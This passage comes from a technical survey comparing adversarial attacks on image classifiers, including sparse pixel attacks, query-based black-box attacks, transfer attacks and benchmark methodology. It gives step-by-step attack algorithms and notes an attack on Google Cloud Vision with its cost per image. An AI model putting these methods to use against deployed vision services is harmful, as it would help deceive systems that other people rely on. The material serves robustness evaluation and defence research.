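GRS also needs less computation than the ensemble. The paper counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so 10,000 steps of GRS take the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes. The ensemble takes up to 70,000, with 30,000 for each of the two versions of sPGD and 10,000 for Sparse-RS. If both kinds of pass count equally, GRS takes 20,000 passes and the ensemble takes up to 50,000.

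In timed tests on CIFAR-10, GRS was 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as the three members of the ensemble. The tests ran every member on every image, but the ensemble normally skips images that an earlier member has already broken. The ensemble's actual speed disadvantage is therefore smaller on networks where sPGD breaks most images.

### Which rules matter

Greedy acceptance has by far the largest effect. When GRS accepted every move instead, robust accuracy rose by 11.5 to 29.2 points on the five CIFAR-10 settings tested and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet.

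Greedy acceptance would not necessarily improve sPGD as much as it improves GRS. On the PreAct ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy was 4.6% under GRS and 26.1% under the version of GRS that accepts every change, but only 9.4% under sPGD, which also accepts every change. GRS draws its swaps partly at random, so it depends heavily on rejecting the bad ones. sPGD follows the gradient more consistently and can do well without rejections on networks where the gradient is informative.

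The other rules have smaller effects. On CIFAR-10, choosing new colours at random raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels at random raised it by 0.5 to 1.3 points. These two tests used an earlier version of GRS, which performs about equally well on CIFAR-10. Allowing the attack to propose the same pixels repeatedly raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points on sTRADES and by 1.1 to 2.0 points on the three robust convolutional networks for ImageNet, but made little difference elsewhere.

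The result for sTRADES is hard to explain. The gradient's rankings there are worse than random, and its choice of colour is no better than chance. Yet GRS still beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points, and replacing GRS's gradient-based choices with random ones made it weaker. The measurements covered only single moves at two points in the search, so they may not show what makes the gradient useful over a full run.

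### Where GRS loses

GRS lost most clearly to the ensemble on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained against ℓ2 attacks, where it missed 50 images that the ensemble broke and broke only 15 that the ensemble missed. Even the unprojected version of sPGD, run alone, did slightly better than GRS. More steps didn't make up the difference, as the earlier version of GRS still left 5.6% of images unbroken after 23,000 steps, which took about as much computation as the full ensemble.

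GRS also did worse than the ensemble on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 at k = 100, where it failed on 0.9% of images and the ensemble failed on 0.3%. At k = 50 on the same network, GRS was significantly weaker with one of three random seeds. On one of the robust ImageNet networks at k = 20, robust accuracy was 20.3% under GRS, 19.8% under Sparse-RS and 19.1% under the ensemble, but the difference between GRS and the ensemble was not significant.

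Even where GRS breaks more images overall, it misses some that the ensemble breaks. Across the 13 CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed. On the ImageNet XCiT at k = 50, combining the two lowered robust accuracy to 23.4%, three percentage points lower than GRS alone.

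## Growing the number of changed pixels compared with fixing it

An attack with a fixed limit of ten pixels changes ten even when two would be enough, and it fails on an image that needs eleven. An attack that grows its set of changed pixels adapts the number to each image, but a bad early choice can leave it with far more changes than necessary.

An early comparison by Césaire and colleagues shows both weaknesses. They attacked every test image that a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 classified correctly, and each of the three attacks below succeeded on every image.

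| Attack | Mean values changed | Median | Model propagations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brendel–Bethge | 8.3 | 8 | 1,927 |
| VFGA | 17.0 | 11 | 99 |
| Sparse-RS, k = 10 pixels | 29.8 | 30 | 49, plus the search for k |

Ten pixels was the smallest limit at which Sparse-RS broke every image, and finding it took several hours. VFGA needed no such search and changed about 40% fewer values on average. (Its count of 99 propagations is probably too low.)

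VFGA did better than Sparse-RS on the typical image but much worse on difficult ones, which the average doesn't show. On its hardest image, VFGA changed 285 values, while Sparse-RS succeeded on the same image by changing at most 30. Césaire and colleagues also found that Sparse-RS had the higher success rate at small budgets, and that VFGA caught up only at about 105 changed values.

The table also counts changed colour values rather than pixels, which favours VFGA. The 17 values VFGA changed could lie in anywhere from six to 17 pixels, so it may well have changed more pixels than Sparse-RS did.

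### What it costs to find k

An attack that changes a fixed number of pixels, k, needs a k large enough for the hardest images. Against an Inception-v3 classifier trained on ImageNet, Sparse-RS succeeded on 99.62% of 6,000 images with a limit of 90 pixels. Raising the limit to 100 let it succeed on the remaining 23 or so, but increased the mean number of changed color values across all images from 267 to 297. VFGA, which adds pixels until the attack succeeds, changed a mean of 198 values and a median of 64. Finding the right k for Sparse-RS also took several days.

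Choosing k separately for each image would avoid the waste, but it requires several runs per image, and the failed runs use the most queries. Suppose the attack must change at least six pixels in an image to succeed and may use 10,000 queries per run. A bisection between 1 and 16 tests limits of 8, 4, 6 and 5. The runs at 8 and 6 stop as soon as they succeed, perhaps after a few hundred queries, but the runs at 4 and 5 each use all 10,000.

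Growing the set works less well when the attack has to reach a particular class, because it then needs more changes and has more chances to make a bad one. In targeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Sparse-RS with k = 30 changed 89 values on average, while VFGA changed 641, or 154 with ten times as many draws per step. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, VFGA had the lower median on both networks tested, but its mean on VGG-16 was slightly higher than that of Sparse-RS, at 1,436 values against 1,399.

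### Growing attacks under a fixed limit

We can also compare the approaches by setting a limit of k pixels and counting the images each attack breaks within it. This puts attacks that were not designed for a limit at a disadvantage. Zhong and Liu note that SparseFool and GreedyFool get much weaker if their perturbations are projected to a fixed number of pixels. With 20 pixels, SparseFool left 49% to 64% of images unbroken on eight CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, while the sparse ensemble left 5% to 14%.

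*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* extends the comparison to three more attacks. The table gives the range of robust accuracy, in percent, on robust networks from RobustBench.

| Attack | Nine CIFAR-10 networks, k = 20 | Four ImageNet networks, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GRS | 3.1–11.8 | 4.0–26.4 |
| Sparse ensemble | 4.7–13.7 | 4.2–28.4 |
| PGD₀ | 15.1–29.5 | 26.7–55.1 |
| σ-zero | 18.8–37.1 | 5.5–37.2 |
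| GreedyPixel | 48.2–69.4 | 19.0–58.6 |

In this test, GreedyPixel could change only the k pixels at the top of its initial ranking. It could still improve their colours but could not replace a badly chosen pixel. The test is harsh because GreedyPixel was designed to make small changes across a whole image.

PGD₀ has a fixed limit k on the number of changed pixels, like GRS and the ensemble, but it was no better than σ-zero on several CIFAR-10 networks and far worse on all four ImageNet networks. Fixing k therefore does not by itself make an attack strong. On the two networks trained against sPGD, where gradients are misleading, the three weaker attacks failed on 74% to 78% of images for sAT and 83% to 86% for sTRADES, while the ensemble failed on 35% and 61%.

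### Two conflicting results for σ-zero

The σ-zero results in this table are surprising because Cinà and colleagues had reported that σ-zero beat fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 configurations. The one exception they name is a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 attacks. They gave σ-zero, PGD₀ and both versions of sPGD 1,000 steps each, and gave Sparse-RS 2,000 queries.

Their count slightly favours σ-zero. A fixed-budget attack beat it at one or more budgets on six of the 18 networks, though never by more than two percentage points. But on ImageNet, with a limit of 100 changed colour values, σ-zero fooled each of six networks on 4 to 13 percentage points more images than the best fixed-budget attack did.

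Unlike the earlier comparison, the later one ran every attack for 10,000 steps, counted pixels instead of colour values, and let σ-zero run to the end without giving it the limit. It also used different CIFAR-10 networks, but the two comparisons share three robust ImageNet networks.

### Channels or pixels

σ-zero minimises the number of changed colour values, or channels, so it has no reason to put several changes in the same pixel, even though a pixel limit counts them as one. Suppose it can fool a network either by changing 30 channels in 15 pixels or by changing 22 channels in 22 pixels. It prefers the second solution, which breaks a 20-pixel limit, although the first one respects it.

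The results on the three networks that both papers tested show how much this could matter. The table gives the percentage of images that the attacks failed to break. The figures for channels come from Cinà and colleagues, and those for pixels come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

| Network | Attack | 50 channels | 150 channels | 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT | σ-zero | 34.9 | 12.2 | 37.2 |
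| XCiT | sPGD, stronger version | – | 21.5 | 30.5 |
| XCiT | Sparse-RS | – | 48.3 | 40.3 |
| ResNet-50 | σ-zero | 8.6 | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50 | sPGD, stronger version | – | 4.1 | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Sparse-RS | – | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-18 | σ-zero | 7.2 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-18 | sPGD, stronger version | – | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Sparse-RS | – | 7.3 | 6.5 |

Fifty pixels contain 150 channels, but σ-zero's results at 50 pixels are close to its results at 50 channels and much worse than those at 150. This is probably because most of its changes fall in different pixels, so it uses only about a third of the channels available. This reverses the ranking on the XCiT, where σ-zero is well ahead of sPGD when both may change 150 channels but well behind when both may change 50 pixels.

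The comparison is inexact because the two papers used different samples of 1,000 images and the columns differ in the number of steps (1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 for σ-zero). But the 25-point gap on the XCiT is far too large to be sampling error.

The CIFAR-10 results fit the same explanation, although no robust network appears in both papers. On seven networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, σ-zero left 19% to 26% of images unbroken when it could change 24 channels and 1% to 6% when it could change 50. In the other paper, it left 19% to 37% unbroken when it could change 20 pixels. That is much closer to the 24-channel range, even though 20 pixels contain 60 channels.

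A different attack confirms that the unit matters. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, built a minimum-norm attack that can count either channels or pixels. Its pixel version replaces the number of changed pixels with the smooth sum

Σ [1 − exp(−(r² + g² + b²) / 2s²)],

where r, g and b are the changes to one pixel's three channels, and s shrinks during the run. Three large changes count as about 1 if they share a pixel and about 3 if they don't. In the channel version, they count as about 3 either way. Heshmati and colleagues found that the channel version was better at keeping down the number of changed channels, and the pixel version at keeping down the number of changed pixels. σ-zero's smooth count could be adapted in the same way, but neither comparison tested such a version.

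### Steps, stopping and settings

The number of steps explains part of the conflict. Cinà and colleagues repeated some of their tests with five times as many steps. With a limit of 24 channels, the share of images that Sparse-RS broke rose by 5 to 13 percentage points on seven robust CIFAR-10 networks, while σ-zero's share rose by only 1 to 4. On one network Sparse-RS overtook σ-zero, breaking 82.9% of images against 80.9%. Random search needs more time, so a short test overstates σ-zero's advantage.

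The number of steps can't explain the reversal on the XCiT, however. Sparse-RS had 10,000 queries in both the longer test and the later comparison. In the longer test, with 150 channels, σ-zero was still 36 points ahead of it. In the later comparison, with 50 pixels, the lead was only three points, although σ-zero had twice as many steps.

Early stopping is also an unlikely cause. In their fixed-budget tests, Cinà and colleagues stopped σ-zero as soon as it found an adversarial example within the limit. Without early stopping, it returns the sparsest example it has found, which must also be within the limit if any earlier one was. Success rates with and without early stopping differed by at most 0.6 points on all 12 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, stopping early reduced the average number of passes from 2,000 to 650.

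This reasoning only holds if the attack and the limit use the same unit. In a test that counts pixels, σ-zero might find a solution with 15 pixels and 30 channels, then discard it for one with 22 pixels and 22 channels because it changes fewer channels. Stopping at the first example within the pixel limit would have kept the better solution. Such losses would add to the effect of counting channels, but nobody has measured how often they happen.

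The competitors' settings also changed. Cinà and colleagues ran the other attacks with default settings, while the later comparison took its Sparse-RS settings from the sparse ensemble. Zhong and Liu had tuned those settings and found them stronger than the originals. The tuning may be why Sparse-RS did better on the XCiT with 50 pixels than with 150 channels, although every 50-pixel perturbation is also allowed under the 150-channel limit. Random search may also work better when it recolours whole pixels. The published results can't separate these two effects.

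### Is minimising the number of changes a handicap?

Unlike σ-zero, a fixed-budget attack devotes its whole search to the margin, which should help on images where changing k pixels is barely enough to fool the classifier. σ-zero's objective might therefore explain its poor CIFAR-10 results.

The evidence that fixing the number of changed pixels makes an attack stronger is weak. When every attack counted channels, σ-zero usually matched or beat the fixed-budget attacks, even with 5,000 steps. It also did well on some networks when the limit was in pixels. On two robust ImageNet ResNet-50s, it left 8.1% and 6.9% of images correctly classified, not significantly different from 7.7% and 6.7% for GRS. GRS was significantly stronger on the other three ImageNet networks, by 1.5 to 10.8 percentage points.

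Counting channels is the best-supported explanation, followed by the number of steps. Measuring how much the objective contributes would require comparing a pixel-counting version of σ-zero with GRS on the same images, then repeating the test with k fixed in that version.

### Which approach to use

For measuring robust accuracy at a published k, a fixed-budget attack is the better choice. It can use the whole budget on every image, even when less would be enough, because robust accuracy depends only on whether the attack succeeds. GRS or the sparse ensemble suits a limit in pixels. If the limit is in channels, σ-zero is a strong candidate too, though Sparse-RS should run alongside it on networks whose gradients may be misleading.

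A minimum-norm attack is more useful for finding how many changes each image needs, or for plotting robust accuracy against k from a single run. The curve should use the unit the attack minimises, because counting σ-zero's changes in pixels can make a network look much more robust than it is. VFGA can also give a quick first estimate, but a single result can be far off, as when it made 285 changes to an image that needed no more than 30.

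The two approaches also work well in sequence. If σ-zero runs first, any image it breaks within k pixels needs no further attack. On the ResNet-50 in the table above, that would leave 69 of 1,000 images for GRS or the ensemble. To find the smallest k for a particular image, one can take σ-zero's result as an upper limit and run a fixed-budget attack at smaller values until it fails.

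## Searching without gradients

An attacker who can't compute gradients has to query the classifier to learn about it, so the query budget matters as much as the perturbation budget. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) distinguishes score-based attacks, which use a score for every class, from decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. Transfer attacks can avoid queries by building the adversarial example on a different model.

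### Estimating a gradient from scores

The most direct replacement for a gradient is a finite difference. To estimate the slope for one input value, the attacker measures the loss with that value raised by a small amount h and again with it lowered by h, then divides the difference by 2h. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculate that one full gradient for the Inception-v3 network takes 536,406 evaluations, because each input has 268,203 colour values. At 20 milliseconds per evaluation, a single step would take about three hours. ZOO therefore estimates the slope for one value or a small batch at a time and updates those before moving on, starting with the pixels that seem most important.

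*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) uses natural evolution strategies (NES), which measure slopes along random directions instead of single coordinates. With q random directions uᵢ and a small distance σ, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/2qσ) Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

The gradient estimate ĝ weights each direction by how much the loss rises along it. The attack then uses ĝ in place of the true gradient in projected gradient descent.

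If the loss is nearly linear over the distance σ, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(q/(q + d)), where q is the number of directions and d is the number of input values. For Inception-v3 and 25 directions, this is about 0.01, so a step along the estimate makes about 1% as much progress as an equally long step along the true gradient. But the estimate takes 50 queries, while the true gradient takes 536,406, so the estimate gives about 100 times as much progress per query.

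### SimBA and the price of a small step

SimBA, from Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, doesn't estimate a gradient at all:

1. Pick a random direction that the attack has not tried yet, such as one colour value of one pixel.
2. Add a fixed step in that direction. Keep the change if the probability of the true class falls.
3. Otherwise subtract the step instead, and keep that change if the probability falls. If neither helps, leave the direction alone.
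4. Repeat until the label changes.

The directions are at right angles and the attack uses each only once, so the squared step sizes add up to the square of the perturbation's ℓ2 size. After T steps of size s, the ℓ2 size is at most s√T. With Guo and colleagues' step size of 0.2, this limit is 2 after 100 steps and 4 after 400.

A larger step saves queries but produces a larger perturbation. Guo and colleagues found that the probability of the true class falls almost in proportion to the step size, on average. Suppose an image needs 400 steps of 0.2, and each step takes 1.45 queries, in the middle of the range they report:

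| Step size | Steps needed | Queries | ℓ2 size | Steps allowed by an ℓ2 limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,160 | 2.83 | 1,600 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 580 | 4.00 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 290 | 5.66 | 100 |

Halving the step doubles the queries and makes the perturbation 29% shorter. With steps of 0.4, the attack would exceed the limit halfway through.

A step can also be too small, because SimBA may run out of directions before it changes the label. On the linear classifier with weights (4, 2, 1, 1) and a margin of 1.2, steps of 0.1 in all four features lower the margin by only 0.8, so the attack fails.

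A second version of the attack searches along low-frequency wave patterns that cover the whole image, instead of changing single colour values as the pixel version does. Adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the true class's probability for 98% of these directions, compared with 73% of single colour values, and the median number of queries on ImageNet fell from 944 to 582. But in targeted attacks, the wave version failed on about 2.5% of images within 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them.

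Guo and colleagues also ran SimBA against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, trying to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images. The attack succeeded on about 70% of them within 5,000 queries. At their reported price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, that many queries cost at most $7.50 per image.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use the whole perturbation budget from the first query. Their ℓ∞ attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random. It then picks a square at a random position and sets the change in each colour channel to +ε or −ε across the whole square. If the margin falls, it keeps the new square, and otherwise it goes back. (Sparse-RS applies the same accept-or-reject search to a limited number of pixels.)

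The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, for the same reason that gradient attacks shorten their steps. On a 224×224 image with a budget of 10,000 queries, they start at 50 pixels wide and shrink to 35 after 10 queries, 18 after 200 and 3 after 8,000.

Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters across the image. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the largest number of filter positions. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested each design choice on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with an ε of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels:

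| Changed region | Signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | independent | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Square | independent | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one per channel | random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

On a VGG-16 network, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone changed the label of at least half the images.

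Unlike SimBA, Square Attack can overwrite an earlier change that turns out to be unhelpful. Against Inception-v3, with an ℓ2 limit of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the low-frequency version of SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and the ℓ2 version of Square Attack failed on 7.1%.

Square Attack can also succeed where gradients are misleading, which is why AutoAttack includes it. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, has masked gradients under ℓ2 attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, it kept 59.8% accuracy under PGD with 100 restarts but only 16.7% under one run of Square Attack.

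Recent results confirm that Square Attack needs few queries on a typical image. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) measured an average of 221 queries and a median of 31 on Inception-v3. The hardest 5% of images averaged 2,779 queries and accounted for nearly two thirds of the total. The paper's own attack, RIBA, needed significantly fewer queries on those images but more on average over all images. On a vision transformer, Square Attack's average was similar, at 204, but its median rose to 102, probably because its stripes work less well on networks without convolutions. *RobustBlack* (2024) adds that random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks.

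### Starting from a wrong label and moving inward

SimBA and Square Attack start from the clean image and use small changes in the classifier's scores to guide the search. This approach doesn't work when only the label is visible, because the label stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that a label-only attack has to search near that boundary, where small changes to the image can change the label.

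The Boundary Attack, from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original. For an untargeted attack, this is random noise, redrawn if the classifier happens to give it the original label. For a targeted attack, it is a real image of the target class. The attack then moves towards the original:

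1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original.
2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong, and otherwise return to the previous one.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of those steps should leave the image misclassified. When far fewer do, the attack shortens the sideways step. The steps toward the original image also have to shrink as the modified image gets closer to it. If each successful step removes 1% of the remaining distance, halving the distance takes 69 such steps.

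When an outward search runs out of queries, its perturbation is within the budget but the classifier still labels the input correctly. An inward search always has an adversarial example to return, though the perturbation may be far too large. A 100% success rate for an inward attack therefore means little unless success also requires the perturbation to be within a stated size limit.

Guo and colleagues' comparison on an ImageNet ResNet-50 gives an idea of what losing the scores costs. They took the Boundary Attack's figures from earlier work:

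| Attack | Feedback | Average queries | Average ℓ2 size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, low-frequency | scores | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| SimBA, pixels | scores | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| NES | scores | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Boundary Attack, low-frequency | label | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |

The gap in queries between score-based and label-only attacks depends on which attacks are compared. NES uses the classifier's scores but still needs nearly as many queries as the low-frequency Boundary Attack, which uses only labels. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks now need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands.

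Running the Boundary Attack until it stops improving takes far longer. On a ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues counted 1.2 million forward passes per image, compared with about 7 forward and 37 backward passes for DeepFool. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the Boundary Attack would cost $1,800 per image. Its median perturbation was about 15% longer than DeepFool's and a third shorter than Carlini and Wagner's. Much of this effort goes into refining the perturbation, and Brendel and colleagues note that making it merely imperceptible takes many fewer queries.

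The attack is also unaffected by defences that only hide the gradient. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks protected by defensive distillation, it still found small perturbations, while FGSM failed.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack learns little from a failed step, because it simply discards it. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses failures and successes alike to estimate the direction of the gradient. Each round has three parts:

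1. Bisect the line between the current misclassified image and the original, to get close to the boundary.
2. Try many small random changes from there. Average their directions, counting a change as positive if the label is wrong and negative if it is right.
3. Step along the average, away from the original class. If the label becomes right again, halve the step until it is wrong.

The next round's bisection uses this extra room to shrink the perturbation. The random changes take most of the queries. Chen and colleagues use 100 in the first round and 100√t in round t, while a bisection takes about 18 queries on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet. A budget of 1,000 queries covers only about five rounds.

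The table gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original on standard ResNets:

| Task | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
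| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

Whether an attack seems to work can depend on the query budget. At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, HopSkipJump succeeds on fewer than half of the images after 1,000 queries but on more than half after 5,000.

Returning to the boundary in every round may waste queries. *Triangle Attack* (2021), which describes a label-only attack that skips this step, found that adding a bisection to each iteration lowered the success rate, and longer bisections lowered it further, because the queries were more useful elsewhere. HopSkipJump can't drop the step so easily, because its gradient estimate only works near the boundary.

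### RayS

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) needs neither a gradient estimate nor a misclassified starting image. It measures how far it must move from the clean image along a straight line before the label changes, and searches for the direction with the shortest distance. It considers only directions in which every input value moves up or down by the same amount, since strong ℓ∞ perturbations usually have this form. That still leaves 2³⁰⁷² directions for a CIFAR-10 image, so the attack starts with one direction and flips the signs of blocks of values, using smaller blocks as the search continues.

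For each new direction, RayS first makes one query at the best radius so far. If the classifier still labels that point correctly, RayS drops the direction. Otherwise, it bisects to find the new, smaller radius.

Suppose the linear classifier's weights are (4, −2, 1, 1), all four features are 0.5, and the margin is 1.2. RayS starts with the all-positive sign direction, and moving any distance in that direction leaves the label unchanged.

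| Signs tried | Radius checked | Label | Best radius afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| − − − − | none yet | wrong | 0.30 |
| + + − − | 0.30 | right | 0.30 |
| − − + + | 0.30 | right | 0.30 |
| + − − − | 0.30 | right | 0.30 |
| − + − − | 0.30 | wrong | 0.15 |
| − + + − | 0.15 | right | 0.15 |
| − + − + | 0.15 | right | 0.15 |

The result, 0.15, is the true minimum. Five of the seven directions took one query each, whereas finding a radius to within 0.001 by bisection takes eight or nine queries.

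RayS measures every perturbation outward from the clean image, but the best radius it has found only shrinks, as in an inward search. On a deep network, it can stop at a direction that no single sign flip improves, even if flipping two signs together would. It still exposes some weak defences. On several published models, Chen and Gu found robust accuracy up to 28 percentage points lower under RayS than under PGD.

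### How the starting point affects the result

A search that starts from a misclassified image and moves toward the original can only follow the part of the decision boundary it reaches first. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at two different perturbations. Both were about the same size, so the starting point had little effect on perturbation size for that image.

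The starting image matters more for targeted attacks, which can't start from noise and usually begin with an unrelated photograph. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's targeted perturbations were 13 times as long as its untargeted ones. Reaching one particular class is harder in any case, but Chen and colleagues also suspect that an arbitrary starting photograph can trap the search in a bad local minimum. The gradient-based Brendel–Bethge attack also depends on a misclassified starting image.

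*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) proposes a different method for the early part of the search. An image of the target class that is still far from the original can often change a great deal without losing its label, so using queries to trace the exact boundary there has little benefit. The attack uses the edges in the images to bring large regions closer to the original, then refines smaller patches. Once further progress becomes difficult, a boundary-following attack can start from its result.

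### Attacks built on a substitute

A transfer attack runs a white-box attack on a substitute model and then tries the resulting example on the target. It usually needs a larger perturbation budget because the two models' decision boundaries differ.

Suppose the target is the linear classifier with weights (4, 2, 1, 1), and the substitute has weights (2, 4, 1, 1). Both have a margin of 1.2 with every feature at 0.5. The table shows what happens when the smallest perturbation for the substitute meets the target:

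| Smallest in | Perturbation found on the substitute | Margin left on the target |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.15, −0.15, −0.15, −0.15) | 0 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.109, −0.218, −0.055, −0.055) | 0.22 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ0 | (0, −0.30, 0, 0) | 0.60 |

The ℓ∞ perturbation transfers perfectly because it depends only on the signs of the weights, which are the same. The ℓ2 perturbation has to be 22% longer. The sparse one changes the wrong feature, and even lowering that feature to 0 leaves a margin of 0.2 on the target.

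In deep networks, too, an example that barely crosses one model's boundary rarely crosses another's. Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025), in *HORNET*, ran six minimum-norm attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and tested the resulting images on four defended ones. The attacks succeeded on every image against the undefended network, but on at most 5.6% against any defended network.

### Using a few queries to choose the budget

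HORNET combines transfer with a search for the smallest budget that works. It runs a fixed-budget attack such as PGD on the substitute, submits the result to the target, and uses only the label the target returns. It adjusts ε by doubling and bisection, as *AttackBench* does, with up to 20 queries. If the smallest ℓ∞ budget that transfers is 11/255, the attack first succeeds on the fifth query, at 16/255. Bisection then succeeds at 12/255 on the sixth query and fails at 10/255 on the seventh. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the gains level off after five to seven queries. However, every query requires a new attack on the substitute, so HORNET needs much more computation than one would expect from the query count.

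Across the same four defended networks, HORNET with PGD had an average success rate of 98.1%, compared with 75.15% for an older method that raises ε from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.02. Part of that gap may arise because HORNET can double ε past 0.3, where the older method stops. HORNET's perturbations were also much closer in size to the smallest found by any tested attack. On a scale where 1 means as small as those, HORNET scored between 0.68 and 0.97, while the older method scored 0 on three networks and 0.63 on the fourth.

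HORNET's success rate on ImageNet varied widely with the norm. With an undefended substitute model and three adversarially trained targets, its best attack succeeded on all images in ℓ∞, 75% to 91% in ℓ2, 10% to 41% in ℓ1 and 41% to 67% in ℓ0. Using several substitutes helped most against difficult targets. Against a CIFAR-10 network that tries to remove perturbations before classifying, it raised the ℓ∞ success rate of HORNET with APGD from 53.9% to 98.4%.

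In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical about attacks that combine several substitutes with a few queries. They compared such attacks across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including robust targets and different choices of substitute. The queries gave little or no benefit over methods without them, and the attacks did not carry over well to the harder settings. HORNET's results don't necessarily conflict with this, because HORNET uses queries to choose the size of the perturbation. Without them, an attacker would have to pick a budget in advance and accept perturbations larger than most images need.

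In Curl and colleagues' medical-imaging experiment, transfer success depended even less on the perturbation budget when the models were vision transformers than when they were convolutional networks, staying between 91.4% and 92.8% as the budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255. Many of these successes were probably errors the networks would have made without an attack, because they were trained only on ImageNet.

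The same problem affects their comparison of attacks. Six of the seven, from one-step FGSM to the most elaborate iterative method, had transfer success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. The seventh combined the gradients of several networks and reached 92.3%, 1.1 points below its white-box result. Curl and colleagues say it used all the substitutes in a family of architectures. If these included the target, the attack had access to the target's own gradients. Wu and colleagues ruled this out by excluding the target from their set of substitutes.

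## Comparing attacks at equal computing cost

Papers that introduce an attack nearly always report that it beats earlier ones, but each paper chooses its own networks, perturbation budgets and number of steps. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared attacks on the same networks with the same limit on forward and backward passes. They also replaced the usual measures of success with a score that covers a range of budgets.

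### Why the usual measures mislead

The rankings of both attacks and defences can change with ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of the networks moved by at least five places. At the standard budget of 0.5, a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks was 70.3% accurate, compared with 58.9% for one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. At larger budgets, the second network was more accurate.

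The median perturbation size depends only on the easier half of the images. An attack can fail on 49% of the images without changing its median.

Counting iterations is no better a measure of computation, because one step can take two passes or many more. On CIFAR-10, the Foolbox library's version of DeepFool averaged 256 forward and 255 backward passes per image, while the ART library's version averaged 269 forward and 1,341 backward passes. Restarts and searches for a penalty weight add passes that a step count can leave out.

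### The accuracy curve and its area

A curve of robust accuracy against ε starts at the network's accuracy on unaltered images and drops each time ε reaches the size of the smallest perturbation that the attack found for another image. A stronger attack produces a lower curve, with less area under it. The area up to a limit ε₀ equals the average size of the perturbations found, if images that were already misclassified count as zero, and failures and perturbations larger than ε₀ count as ε₀.

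Areas are hard to compare between networks. Cinà and colleagues point out that the area depends on the accuracy at which the curve starts. *AttackBench* therefore converts the area into an optimality score:

score = (ρ₀ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ₀ε₀ − area for the best result).

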